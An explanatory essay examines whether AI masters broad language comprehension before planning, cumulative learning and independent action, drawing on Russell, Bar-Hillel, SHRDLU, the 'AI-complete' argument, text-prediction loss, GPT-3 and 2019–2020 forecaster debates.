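# Whether AI masters language comprehension before other general abilities, and how to test it

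## What the claim says

Language comprehension, as a goal of artificial intelligence (AI), means that a computer system can work out what a text or speaker conveys, including what they imply, well enough to answer new questions about it or act on it. Researchers have worked toward it since the 1950s, alongside other abilities such as planning, learning and acting without supervision. AI may not gain these abilities at the same time. For example, a system might read a short story in which a widow burns a bundle of letters the night before her son comes home. Asked why, it might answer that she is hiding an old affair from him, which the story hints at but never states. Yet the same system, working with four colleagues on a week-long project, could by Wednesday have lost track of what the group agreed on Monday and be working on a step that is no longer needed.

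The ordering claim is that AI reaches human-level comprehension of ordinary language before it reaches human-level planning (choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal), cumulative learning (using what one has learned to learn more) and independent action. If the claim is true, there is a period in which machines can read and explain almost anything but still cannot run a project on their own.

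### The systems and how researchers measure them

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the piece that follows in the text, then shifts the values slightly to improve the next prediction in a similar context. The Stanford linguist Christopher Manning points out in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022) that the text supplies both the prediction tasks and the answers, so the process can run billions of times without anyone labelling anything.

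A reasoning model is a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, until it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. "Agent" is an older and broader term. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes people, robots and corporations. The word now mostly means software that takes actions over many steps, observes their results and adjusts.

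Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark under stated conditions, and it matters a good deal whether those people were schoolchildren, paid online workers or specialists. Manning wrote in 2022 that, given a fixed task, developers could often train a system to do it as well as human beings do on average. This claim is limited to fixed tasks and average human performance, and a system that matches the average person on one such task can still do very badly on a new text.

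### Levels of comprehension

People who disagree about whether a machine comprehends language may have different abilities in mind. The most basic is understanding what words and sentences mean. In "Anna rowed to the bank," a reader has to recognize that "bank" means the edge of a river and that Anna did the rowing.

Reference, meaning which person or thing a word stands for, is a little harder. In "Anna gave her sister the car keys because she had drunk too much," the word "she" means Anna. If the sentence ends with "because she had drunk nothing" instead, "she" means the sister, though the grammar is the same. Readers can work this out because they know that people shouldn't drive after drinking alcohol.

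The next level, inference from knowledge of the world, depends mostly on that kind of knowledge. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book on AI and the problem of controlling it, takes an example from a school science test: "Fourth graders are planning a roller-skate race." The pupil has to choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. To answer, the pupil has to know without being told that the children will wear the skates rather than watch the skates race each other, and that the surface is for skating on, not for spectators to sit on. The meaning of "best" also depends on what the planners want, and Russell adds that the answer might change if sadistic army trainers were planning the race.

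Implied meaning is what a speaker conveys by choosing to say one thing rather than another. In his Alignment Newsletter review of Russell's book, Rohin Shah observes that a person asks "Could you get me a coffee?" only if they believe that somewhere nearby sells coffee at a reasonable price. A robot that understands this will come back with a question if the belief is false, while one that understands only the literal words might travel hundreds of miles for the coffee.

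Finally, comprehension includes connecting distant parts of a long text. Suppose the narrator of a novel remarks in the last chapter, "I never learned to swim." A child could understand the sentence, but only a reader who remembers that he claimed in chapter two to have swum out to save his brother will see what it reveals and reinterpret everything in between. Russell's non-fiction example is to read all the documents available up to the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably turn out. In 2019 he judged this well beyond any existing system.

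The Nixon task looks at least as much like political judgment as comprehension, and there is no clear line between the two. This matters for the ordering claim because the more abilities we count as comprehension, the later machines will achieve it and the fewer abilities will be left to come afterwards.

It helps to treat comprehension as a matter of degree, as Manning argues with the word "shehnai", an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held a shehnai understands the word in one way. Someone who has only read about shehnai players sitting at the entrance to a house before a wedding understands it less well on the whole, but knows some cultural connections that the first person lacks. Machine comprehension can be just as uneven. In one of Manning's examples, a system reads a short review of a phone, gives its price correctly, and answers "no" when asked whether the phone has a 20x optical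 zoom, since the review mentions a 5x one. This is real success at the lower levels of comprehension, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system could follow the story of the widow.

The ordering claim therefore concerns broad comprehension, meaning comprehension across subjects, lengths, styles and languages. Without that restriction, the claim would be too easy to satisfy. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, finished in 1971, could already follow simple English instructions for moving children's blocks, but that was not human-level comprehension.

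### First, together or last

The claim is easier to handle with dates in it. Let C be the date at which some AI system first reaches human-level broad comprehension, and let P, L and A be the corresponding dates for planning, cumulative learning and independent action. The ordering claim is then

C < min(P, L, A).

The differences P − C, L − C and A − C are lead times. Defenders of one rival view expect all three to be close to zero. They argue that comprehension arrives together with the other abilities because language is "AI-complete", a problem that only a system with general human-level intelligence could solve. Defenders of the other rival view expect the lead times to be negative, meaning that comprehension comes last.

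These three views do not cover every possibility. Four distinct dates can fall in twenty-four orders, with comprehension first in six, last in six, and in between in twelve. Machines could, for example, comprehend language before they learn cumulatively but after they plan, and then none of the three views would be quite right. The size of the lead also matters. If comprehension came first by only three weeks, the ordering claim would be true but unimportant.

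One reason comprehension might come last is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the accepted explanation, which is that evolution has had a long time to make people good at certain tasks, so these tasks feel effortless, and clumsy human designs struggle to match the result. Most adults follow a conversation easily but find a project plan hard work, so the paradox, taken at face value, puts comprehension late. But it is a rule of thumb, and the same piece concedes that people are often surprised by which things turn out to be easy or hard.

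Russell offers a more specific reason. He thinks machines will probably take longer to reach a human-level understanding of people than to acquire most other capabilities. People can use their own brains to simulate one another. For example, a person can find out how it feels to hit a thumb with a hammer by hitting their own. A machine has to start almost from scratch, with people's outward behavior and the literature of psychology and neuroscience. Understanding people is not quite the same as understanding texts, but the widow's letters make sense only to a reader who understands widows and sons. If Russell is right, machines could reach the upper levels of comprehension well after the lower ones.

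It can be hard to tell from test results which ability an AI mastered first. In December 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind's new language model, Gopher, approached human performance in a few areas, including a high school reading comprehension test, but fell well short in common-sense and mathematical reasoning. Because ordinary reading requires common sense, as the roller-skate question showed, Gopher had not reached broad comprehension, even though its results seem to match what the ordering claim predicts.

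A fair comparison also needs similar people doing work of similar difficulty for each ability. Comparing a high school reading test with a professional's week-long project would favor the claim that AI masters language comprehension first, because AI tends to meet the easier standard first, whichever ability it tests.

### Coming early and defining intelligence

The ordering claim is about when AI masters language comprehension relative to other general abilities. It is easy to confuse with the claim that general intelligence consists of language comprehension, so that any machine with full command of language would be generally intelligent. That claim is about what "general intelligence" means, or perhaps about the nature of minds.

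Someone can believe that comprehension comes early and deny that it defines general intelligence. In a 2020 dispute among online forecasters, one participant thought that larger language models might reach human-like comprehension while general intelligence was still two or three breakthroughs away. Conversely, someone who thinks that following an arbitrary conversation requires every ability a mind has will regard comprehension as the mark of general intelligence, and will therefore not expect it early.

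The two claims are consistent, but anyone who holds both would have to count the system that explains the burned letters and loses track of the project by Wednesday as generally intelligent. Anyone who rejects that conclusion should give up one of the claims.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Perceiving, learning and other abilities matter for what they contribute to successful action. Language comprehension is therefore one means among several, and the definition leaves open when AI will master it.

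### Russell's list of missing breakthroughs

In his book, Russell named four conceptual breakthroughs that AI still needed in 2019 and allowed that a few more might turn up later. He wrote that faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly, and he did not think that more engineers, more data and bigger computers would be enough.

Russell begins with language and common sense. A machine that really understood language could quickly absorb what more than a hundred billion people have learned over tens of thousands of years. But reading requires knowledge, and knowledge largely comes from reading. Russell gives the example of NELL, a project at Carnegie Mellon University that collected over 120 million beliefs from English text on the web between 2010 and 2018. NELL rated only 3 percent of them as confident, and human experts regularly had to remove false ones, such as that Nepal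 is a country also known as the United States. Errors in reading produced false beliefs, which produced further errors in reading. Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would reverse this cycle.

Cumulative learning of concepts and theories comes next. Russell's example is the detection of gravitational waves from two merging black holes in September 2015. Physicists could recognize the signal only because earlier scientists had developed the concepts of mass, fields and relativity, each building on the ones before. Such a learner has to decide which facts are relevant to a problem (the day of the week matters for bridge traffic but not for black holes) and invent new concepts when existing ones are inadequate. Russell thought AI was very far from matching even the cumulative learning that ordinary people do in a lifetime.

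Russell discusses long-range planning under the heading of discovering actions. He estimates that doing a PhD takes about a trillion elementary movements, which no one could plan one at a time. People instead plan with large units such as "apply for a visa", and break them down into smaller units as the moment approaches. Algorithms could already build plans from such units when a human supplied them, but machines had no way to discover the units themselves, as a robot would if it worked out without being told that standing up is useful. Russell called discovering these units the most important step needed to reach human-level AI.

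The last item is managing mental activity, or choosing what to think about. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran millions or billions of computations per move, all of the same kind. Lee probably did only a few thousand, but of many kinds, such as splitting the board into regions, setting goals, and ruling out whole classes of moves. Russell saw no method yet for organizing such varied thinking in a machine.

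He gives much the same list in an undated interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, with some changes. Language becomes "real, rather than superficial, understanding", and its description no longer includes common sense. Managing one's own thinking moves from last place to second. The discovery of actions becomes the broader ability to reason and plan over long time scales, which he again ranks as the most important. His examples of this are driving to work, which involves tens of millions of motor decisions, and a week-long project with colleagues. Neither version gives an order of arrival, and an item's importance or place in the list doesn't imply one. Because comprehension is one of four separate items, one can still ask which comes first, but the answer will depend partly on whether common sense belongs to the language item,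 as in the book, or somewhere else.

The items on the list are also not fully independent. In the book, Russell says that people get their stock of large-scale actions from language and culture. If so, a machine that comprehends language well might learn many of these actions by reading, and planning might follow soon after comprehension. Cumulative learning seems less likely to follow in this way, because reading gives a machine the concepts that earlier scientists wrote down, but not necessarily the ability to add new ones.

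Some later accounts of what AI still lacks leave out language. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, written when large language models were already in wide use, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists at the launch of GPT-5 that artificial general intelligence would arrive once AI systems could learn continuously. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that people in the field had stopped seeing comprehension as the bottleneck. A list of obstacles reflects what its author worries about, and leaving out a problem does not show that it has been solved.

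Shah raises a more basic doubt about Russell's picture. He could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI, without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell describes, and he took this to be the implicit belief behind the research programs of OpenAI and DeepMind. If a single training process can produce all four abilities, we can still ask which comes first, but the answer depends on which is easiest to learn through that process.

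## The argument that language cannot be mastered alone

People who expect comprehension to arrive together with everything else, or after it, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. To understand arbitrary text, a system needs arbitrary knowledge of the world and the ability to draw inferences from it.
2. A system with that knowledge and that ability can do any other intellectual task that people can do.
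3. Therefore no system reaches human-level broad comprehension before it reaches the other abilities.

In the notation above, if the premises hold, then P ≤ C, L ≤ C and A ≤ C, so the ordering claim, C < min(P, L, A), is false. Most of the evidence people offer supports premise 1. The argument depends at least as much on premise 2, which has attracted much less discussion.

### Turing's conversation and Bar-Hillel's box

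In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He chose conversation because it lets the judge bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

Turing's point concerns what a judge can examine through conversation, not what comprehension requires, so it does not support the argument. In the sample, the respondent declines to write the sonnet because it never could write poetry. Someone who understood the request could reasonably give that answer.

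The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel came closer to premise 1 in his work on machine translation. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that a good translator of a novel needs some knowledge of the author's life and of the society in which the story takes place. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that a six-word sentence could pose the same problem. His example was "The box was in the pen," in a story where Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy.

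"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. For one thing to be in another, it has to fit inside. Bar-Hillel gives no measurements, but a writing pen is about a centimeter thick, a toy box perhaps half a meter wide, and a playpen a meter or more across. The box fits only in the playpen, so "pen" means "playpen" here. The reader also has to assume ordinary circumstances, because in a fairy tale the box might be inside a writing pen.

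The surrounding words don't supply these sizes. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that enough words on either side would settle the meaning of the one in the middle. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for intelligent readers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The words are the same, and a program that goes by which words occur near each other will translate one of the two wrongly. (Short puzzles that turn on this kind of knowledge later became a standard test.)

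Bar-Hillel's colleagues first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

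Current language models easily work out what "pen" means here, which Bar-Hillel claimed no "imaginable program" could do. This refutes his forecast but not premise 1, because a system that correctly interprets such sentences and their variations must have something that functions as knowledge of the sizes.

A bigger problem for the argument is that his examples require so little inference. By his own account, people draw the conclusions about the chairs instantaneously. The story of Little John gives no reason to think that a reader must also be capable of inferences that take a week. Bar-Hillel was not trying to show that, either. His practical conclusion was that translation services should employ human editors, and he admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred.

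Bar-Hillel warned that a program can rule out most possible translations and still have most of the work ahead. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program settles all but four words, which keep three renderings each. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 possibilities, and he expected choosing among them to take many times the effort already spent.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

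In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Terry Winograd (1973) agreed that one cannot separate a person's knowledge of language from their other knowledge, but thought it foolish to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation. So he gave his program, SHRDLU, only "a tiny bit of the world", a simulated table with some blocks, pyramids and a box, and a robot arm to move them.

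The program had a grammar, a set of routines for interpreting words and phrases, and a deductive system that worked out consequences and made plans. All three ran at once. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar first parsed "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of a single object. The program checked its model of the table, found no such pyramid, and parsed the sentence again, this time as an instruction to move the blue pyramid onto the block that was in the box.

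SHRDLU could also learn a word and act on it. Winograd told it that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and then asked it to build one. The program cleared a red cube and two pyramids off one of the green cubes and then built the steeple.

The steeple example is a strong case for the argument, because understanding the definition and planning the construction seem to be nearly the same achievement. But Winograd wrote the planning procedures himself, so the example shows only that comprehension and planning can share machinery, not that a program that could comprehend language would have acquired the ability to plan.

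The program had information only about the tabletop scene, and even that was incomplete. It could not answer whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, because the scene contained no example and the program could not inspect its own procedures.

Winograd gives an example that was far beyond SHRDLU. Someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know that nobody mends a Coke bottle or polishes a broken table, and assume that the speaker is explaining the request. SHRDLU's model of the speaker included little more than the assumption that people ask questions to find out what they don't already know.

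To extend the program to furniture polish, someone would have had to write in facts about tables, spills and household repairs, then start again for the next subject. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), John Mallery, a political scientist at MIT, described the same obstacle in other programs. He noted that story-understanding systems in the tradition of Yale's researchers could handle only texts whose background their makers had already coded. He also observed that new rules in rule-based expert systems often interacted with old ones in unexpected ways. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, adds that Winograd had mixed language processing with planning and that it was hard to draw general lessons from the result.

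The failure to go beyond the blocks fits premise 1, since every new subject required more knowledge. But it could equally well be explained by how slow and error-prone it is to write knowledge in by hand. If that was the obstacle, a program that could pick up the knowledge some other way might learn to read about furniture polish without learning to run a furniture business.

### What "AI-complete" borrows from mathematics

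In the late 1980s, Mallery called text understanding "AI-complete", meaning as hard as making computers as intelligent as people, and credited the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reported that many people considered common sense and language understanding AI-complete, meaning that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as a human adult would probably either have already built one that could do everything else or be "a very short step" from doing so.

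In the second half of that sentence, Bostrom allows that comprehension could come first, though only by a short step. A few pages earlier, he notes that a special-purpose algorithm was enough to play chess like a grandmaster, although people had once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably", that a computer would need a high degree of general intelligence to do so. The fact that people use many abilities for a task is therefore weak evidence that machines must.

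Montalvo's term is an analogy with NP-completeness, which has an exact meaning. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer.

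Suppose, for example, that a host wants to know whether a party includes a group of a given size who are all strangers to one another, but has only a program that looks for groups who all know one another. The host can make a new guest list that marks strangers as acquainted and acquaintances as strangers, then run the program on that list. Both problems are NP-complete. The conversion is mechanical, so the program still has to find the group.

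The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a matching definition for AI. Alex_Altair and Costanza R write in *AI-Complete* that his definition requires that people can solve the problem and that a fast procedure can convert any other AI problem into it. They add that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem is.

No one appears to have produced such a conversion from planning or science to comprehension. It is unclear what a proof would look like, because comprehension has no mathematical definition of what counts as an instance or a right answer. In practice, people tend to argue that language and general intelligence are both very hard and that nobody knows how to do either. This gives no reason to think that solving one would help much with the other.

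### A reduction on paper

We can at least try to build one. Let R be a system that comprehends any text as well as a competent adult, and assume nothing else about it. Write down a description d of some task and keep a log h of everything that has happened so far. At step t, give R both texts and ask what to do next:

aₜ = R(d, hₜ, "What should be done next?")

Someone carries out the action aₜ and adds the result to the log, which becomes hₜ₊₁. Then R gets the question again. If this procedure works for every planning task, planning reduces to comprehension and P ≤ C.

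Suppose the task is to move a village library into a new building. This is easy to describe, though riding a bicycle would be much harder, because most of what the rider knows is never put into words. We assume that R understands the description. It can also read the log, however long it gets, because broad comprehension includes connecting distant parts of a long text. If the librarian has written that the boxes must be labeled before anyone packs them, and the log shows that nobody has labeled them, R will get the next step right, as it would in plenty of everyday work.

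Now suppose the task is to win a game of chess. The description gives the rules, the position, and the fact that it is White's turn. R understands all of it and can say how each piece moves and what would count as winning, but it may still have no idea what to play. The rules and the position determine the best move, but the text does not convey it.

Mathematics has more extreme cases. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but mathematicians took over 350 years to prove it. In science, the answer often doesn't even follow from the text. R can understand everything written about two fertilizers and still need a trial to find out which works better.

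The reduction fails here, and its failure shows that the original argument uses "inference" in different senses in premises 1 and 2. Readers need quick inferences, such as working out which pen the box was in. Planners and scientists also need long ones that involve searching through many possibilities nobody has written down.

Following a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one. A defender could object that arbitrary text includes proofs and accounts of military campaigns, but a system might understand these without being able to find the proofs or plan the campaigns. The comparison with NP, if anything, weakens the defender's case, because NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are hard to solve.

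The defender can try to repair the reduction by asking R smaller questions, such as what White's legal moves are and how Black could reply to each. With about thirty moves available at each turn, two moves by each side already give 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. A controlling program that asked R the right questions in the right order could play good chess, but it would be doing much of the planning, whereas the conversion in the party example did none of the solving.

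Still, this repair is the best defense of Bostrom's "very short step". If the controlling program were short and worked for almost any task, planning would follow closely after comprehension, even though comprehension alone was not enough. But arguments from the nature of language cannot show how much has to be added to comprehension.

Reliability raises a similar problem. If R answers 99 percent of questions correctly, it may be as good as a careful human reader. But suppose a task has 200 steps and every step must be right. With 99 percent accuracy on each step and independent mistakes, R would complete the task with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. People get through long tasks partly by noticing and fixing their mistakes. R could do some of this by reading the log, if the log shows that something went wrong.

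### The reply that the system never understood

When a system reads well but fails elsewhere, defenders of the argument can reply that it did not really comprehend what it read. Sometimes they will be right. Suppose a system explains a cake recipe fluently and then tells the cook to add the eggs after baking. We can reasonably suspect that it never understood what the eggs were for, and we can easily check by asking what adding them that late would do to the cake. If it gets this wrong too, the defenders have found a gap in comprehension that the fluent explanation concealed.

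The same check works for the system that loses track of a week-long project. A defender who blames comprehension should expect it to give wrong answers about Monday's agreement even with the minutes in front of it. If it answers every such question correctly and carries on with the abandoned step anyway, the failure lies somewhere else, perhaps in its not consulting the minutes when it should. (Whether a machine can understand anything at all, in the sense that interests philosophers, is a separate question.)

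The thesis cannot be tested if its defender will not name any question about a text that the system should get wrong, and treats failure at the project as sufficient proof that the system did not comprehend. Comprehension then includes planning, learning and independent action by definition, so C can never come before P, L or A, and the ordering claim is false whatever machines do. This standard also implies that most adults do not comprehend the rules of chess, because they cannot find the best move.

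Raising the standard after each success has much the same effect and is harder to notice. Bostrom quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complaining that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Defenders of the argument can avoid this by saying in advance which questions, about which texts, they would accept as a test of comprehension. A system that passed but still could not plan would then be evidence against their argument.

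## How text prediction produces comprehension, and what it was expected to leave out

When Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed giving a translation machine the knowledge it lacked, he answered that nobody could write it all down. Language models learn much of that knowledge without anyone having to list it for them, by training to guess the next piece of a text.

### From a guess to a number

The pieces are called tokens, and they are words or fragments of words. A language model takes in the tokens so far and gives a score z to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

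p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually follow, over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding text)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training shifts the network's adjustable values in whichever direction lowers the loss.

The correction shrinks as the model improves. If the model gave the right token a probability of p, the upward push on that token's score is 1 − p. At p = 0.3 the push is 0.7, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Once a model has learned that "of" usually follows "in front", it gets almost no correction there, and most of what it still learns comes from tokens that it predicts poorly.

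Some of those are hard because they depend on what the text means. An example is the next word in this passage: "Marta lent her bicycle to Ines and borrowed Piet's for the day. She rode it to the lake, left it out in the rain, and came back to find the saddle ruined. That evening she took some money out of her purse and went to apologize to". The next word is "Piet". To see why, a reader has to notice that Ines had Marta's bicycle, so the damaged one was Piet's, and know that people apologize to the person whose things they have damaged.

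Suppose a model has learned only that names in a story tend to reappear. It might give Piet and Ines a probability of 0.3 each and spread the rest over other words. Its loss on "Piet" is then −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. A model that keeps track of the bicycles might give Piet 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The difference on that word is about 1.10. The paragraph has about 55 tokens, so the average loss per token falls by 1.10/55, or about 0.02.

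A second version of the story shows why a model could not get the same improvement from a shortcut. In this version, Marta lends her bicycle to Piet and borrows Ines's, so she apologizes to Ines instead. If both versions are equally common, a model that ignores who lent what to whom can do no better than give each name a probability of 0.5, and its average surprisal at that word cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. To get any lower, the model has to use the relations between the people. Bar-Hillel made the same point with the pen and the inkstand, and training on text prediction rewards a network for learning the difference.

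The argument depends on the training text being varied. If only the first version ever appeared, memorizing "Piet" would do just as well, and the loss would not reveal how the model got there. (Researchers have looked inside models for signs of such tracking, which is a subject of its own.)

### The last fractions of a bit

An improvement of 0.02 is tiny, and training makes the large improvements first. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern, describes the stages of training by the model's loss in bits per character. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers the loss to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. It falls below 3 once the model learns which words tend to appear together. At about 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

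After that the gains get very small. Gwern's example is a sentence of a little over 70 characters about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. Worse mistakes can add even less to the average. Gwern estimates that when a story has someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead for no reason, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

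He estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and argues that a model does worse than this because of everything it fails to understand, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer. The stages are rough, but they explain why comprehension comes late in training and why it is hard to tell from a model's average loss which kind of comprehension it has.

Gwern also explains why this argument had never convinced him. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to understand what it reads, but not that any real training would reach that loss. Only an experiment could settle that, because the subtler lessons might require more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity memorizing facts.

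### What GPT-3 showed

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable values, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, mostly in text from the internet. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on many examples of that task. GPT-3 could often do a task from just a few examples typed before the question.

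If someone types "tca = cat, gdo = dog, rbid = bird, sfhi =" and lets the model continue, the best prediction is "fish". The model has to work out from the text what the writer wants, because nobody has told it to unscramble words and none of its adjustable values change while it answers. GPT-3 handled arithmetic, translation, anagrams and college-entrance analogy questions this way, with varying success.

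Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and notes that nobody had designed the model to do it. The model plausibly learned it because the internet is full of glossaries, price lists and pages of questions and answers, where working out the pattern from the first few entries reduces the prediction loss on later ones.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the GPT-3 paper changed what was holding the field back. He recalls that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big, because progress seemed to depend on better algorithms. With GPT-3, just training a bigger model would improve performance on many practical tasks.

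This was good evidence about comprehension but weaker evidence about cumulative learning, because GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, or perhaps 1,500 words. Once the examples were no longer in that text, the model lost whatever it had gained from them. Russell's gravitational-wave physicists needed to retain what they learned and build on it.

### Why text teaches reading better than running a project

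Text is plentiful, and as Manning pointed out, it already contains the answers a model is trained to predict. It also records what people understood. For example, one character in a novel might ask, "Could you get me a coffee?" and another might reply, "The machine's broken." The reply shows that the second character understood the question as a request. To predict the reply well, a model has to treat the question as a request too, so the writer has in effect labeled the implied meaning without intending to. Nearly every page of writing contains similar examples.

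There is no comparable archive of people running projects. They write the final report, and perhaps minutes of the meetings, but they seldom record the moment when someone read the minutes and realized that the afternoon's work was pointless.

The training also differs from a project in that the model never acts. If it gives "Ines" too high a probability, the next word is still "Piet", and the story continues as its author wrote it. But when people later use the model to write, it continues from its own words, so one early mistake can lead to others.

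The loss formula contains no goal, either. It adds up the surprisal of each token, and nothing in it depends on whether a plan worked. For a model trained on 1,500 words at a time, no training example could connect an agreement made in March with a decision in June unless it described both within a few pages.

Training on text prediction rewards planning, but only weakly and in few places. Text is full of people with goals, so perfect prediction does seem to require a good deal of planning. A perfect predictor would have to estimate what a grandmaster would play next in a recorded game, or which experiment a scientist would choose next in a laboratory notebook. But a model with an achievable loss can predict most of the notebook from the scientist's habits and spread probability across the options at the hard choices. If it gives five experiments equal probability, its loss on that choice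 is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. In a notebook of 10,000 tokens, predicting the choice perfectly would lower the average loss per token by only 0.00016 nats.

### Forecasts of a reader that could not act

Some forecasters took this imbalance seriously early on. In 2019, a year before GPT-3, Matthew Barnett predicted on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI forecasters write, that some system would probably reach human level in natural language processing within 20 years. He made four claims:

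1. Existing techniques would be enough, given more computing power and data. They could already summarize, complete paragraphs and hold a conversation in a rudimentary way.
2. The cost of training would fall about tenfold over the coming decades.
3. A human-level system would cost less than $5 billion in 2019 dollars, and perhaps less than $1 billion.
4. So many jobs involve writing and summarizing that somebody would be willing to pay this.

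The estimate in the third claim starts from the $50,000 cost of replicating GPT-2. A tenfold fall brings that to $5,000. Barnett then imagined a model with about 300 trillion adjustable values, a high estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain. That is 200,000 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so the estimated cost is 200,000 × $5,000 = $1 billion.

The calculation assumes that cost grows in proportion to model size. In practice, larger models also need more text, so cost grows faster than that. But nobody had shown that a model needs one value per synapse to read well, so the estimate could also be too high. The rule worked well for a smaller increase in size. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, so multiplying GPT-2's $50,000 training cost by 117 gives $5.85 million. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million.

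Barnett said he would call such a system generally intelligent, though probably not very dangerous, because it would lack "world-optimization capabilities". He therefore believed both that comprehension comes early and that it amounts to general intelligence. One commenter thought he was too relaxed about the danger, because a system with human-level language processing could continue a mathematician's research diary as the mathematician would, and that might be all it takes to do research. This uses the same procedure as the village library example, with a diary instead of a log, and it fails in the same way when the next entry needs a new idea.

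Daniel Kokotajlo and a forecaster who posted as SDM had a more detailed dispute in 2020. In August, SDM went through Russell's list of missing abilities in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. SDM expected larger versions of GPT-3 to supply language comprehension, perhaps by 2025, and thought reinforcement learning might then supply cumulative learning. SDM thought AI would still lack the ability to discover new actions and manage its mental activity, and would therefore be unable to make long-range plans. Kokotajlo put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 39 percent, while SDM put it at 5 percent.

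The two took up the question again in the comments under Gwern's 2020 post linking to a new OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported that loss falls smoothly as models grow, for images and video as well as text. If the curve continued and some future "GPT-6" predicted text almost as well as people do, what would it be like?

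SDM described a model that would be very strange to talk to, perhaps like an articulate amnesiac. Connecting it to a simple search program would produce humanlike comprehension with "incredibly dumb agentive behaviour", because the program couldn't use what the model understood. SDM suggested that people may find this hard to picture because comprehension and agency have always come together in humans, so when we imagine a machine that reads as well as we do, we imagine it acting like a person too.

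Kokotajlo agreed that human-level text prediction might come long before human-level ability in everything else. But he thought developers could retrain the predictor as an agent "fairly easily", or combine it with tree search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and replies, while a neural network picks out promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. A language model might similarly pick out and evaluate actions in the world.

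SDM replied that Go offers a small, fixed set of moves. In the real world, many possible actions are unknown until somebody thinks of them, and a goal that takes decades may involve millions of small steps. A search would need an estimate of how sending a particular email on Tuesday changes the chance of success years later, and SDM thought building such an estimator would be at least as hard as building the language model.

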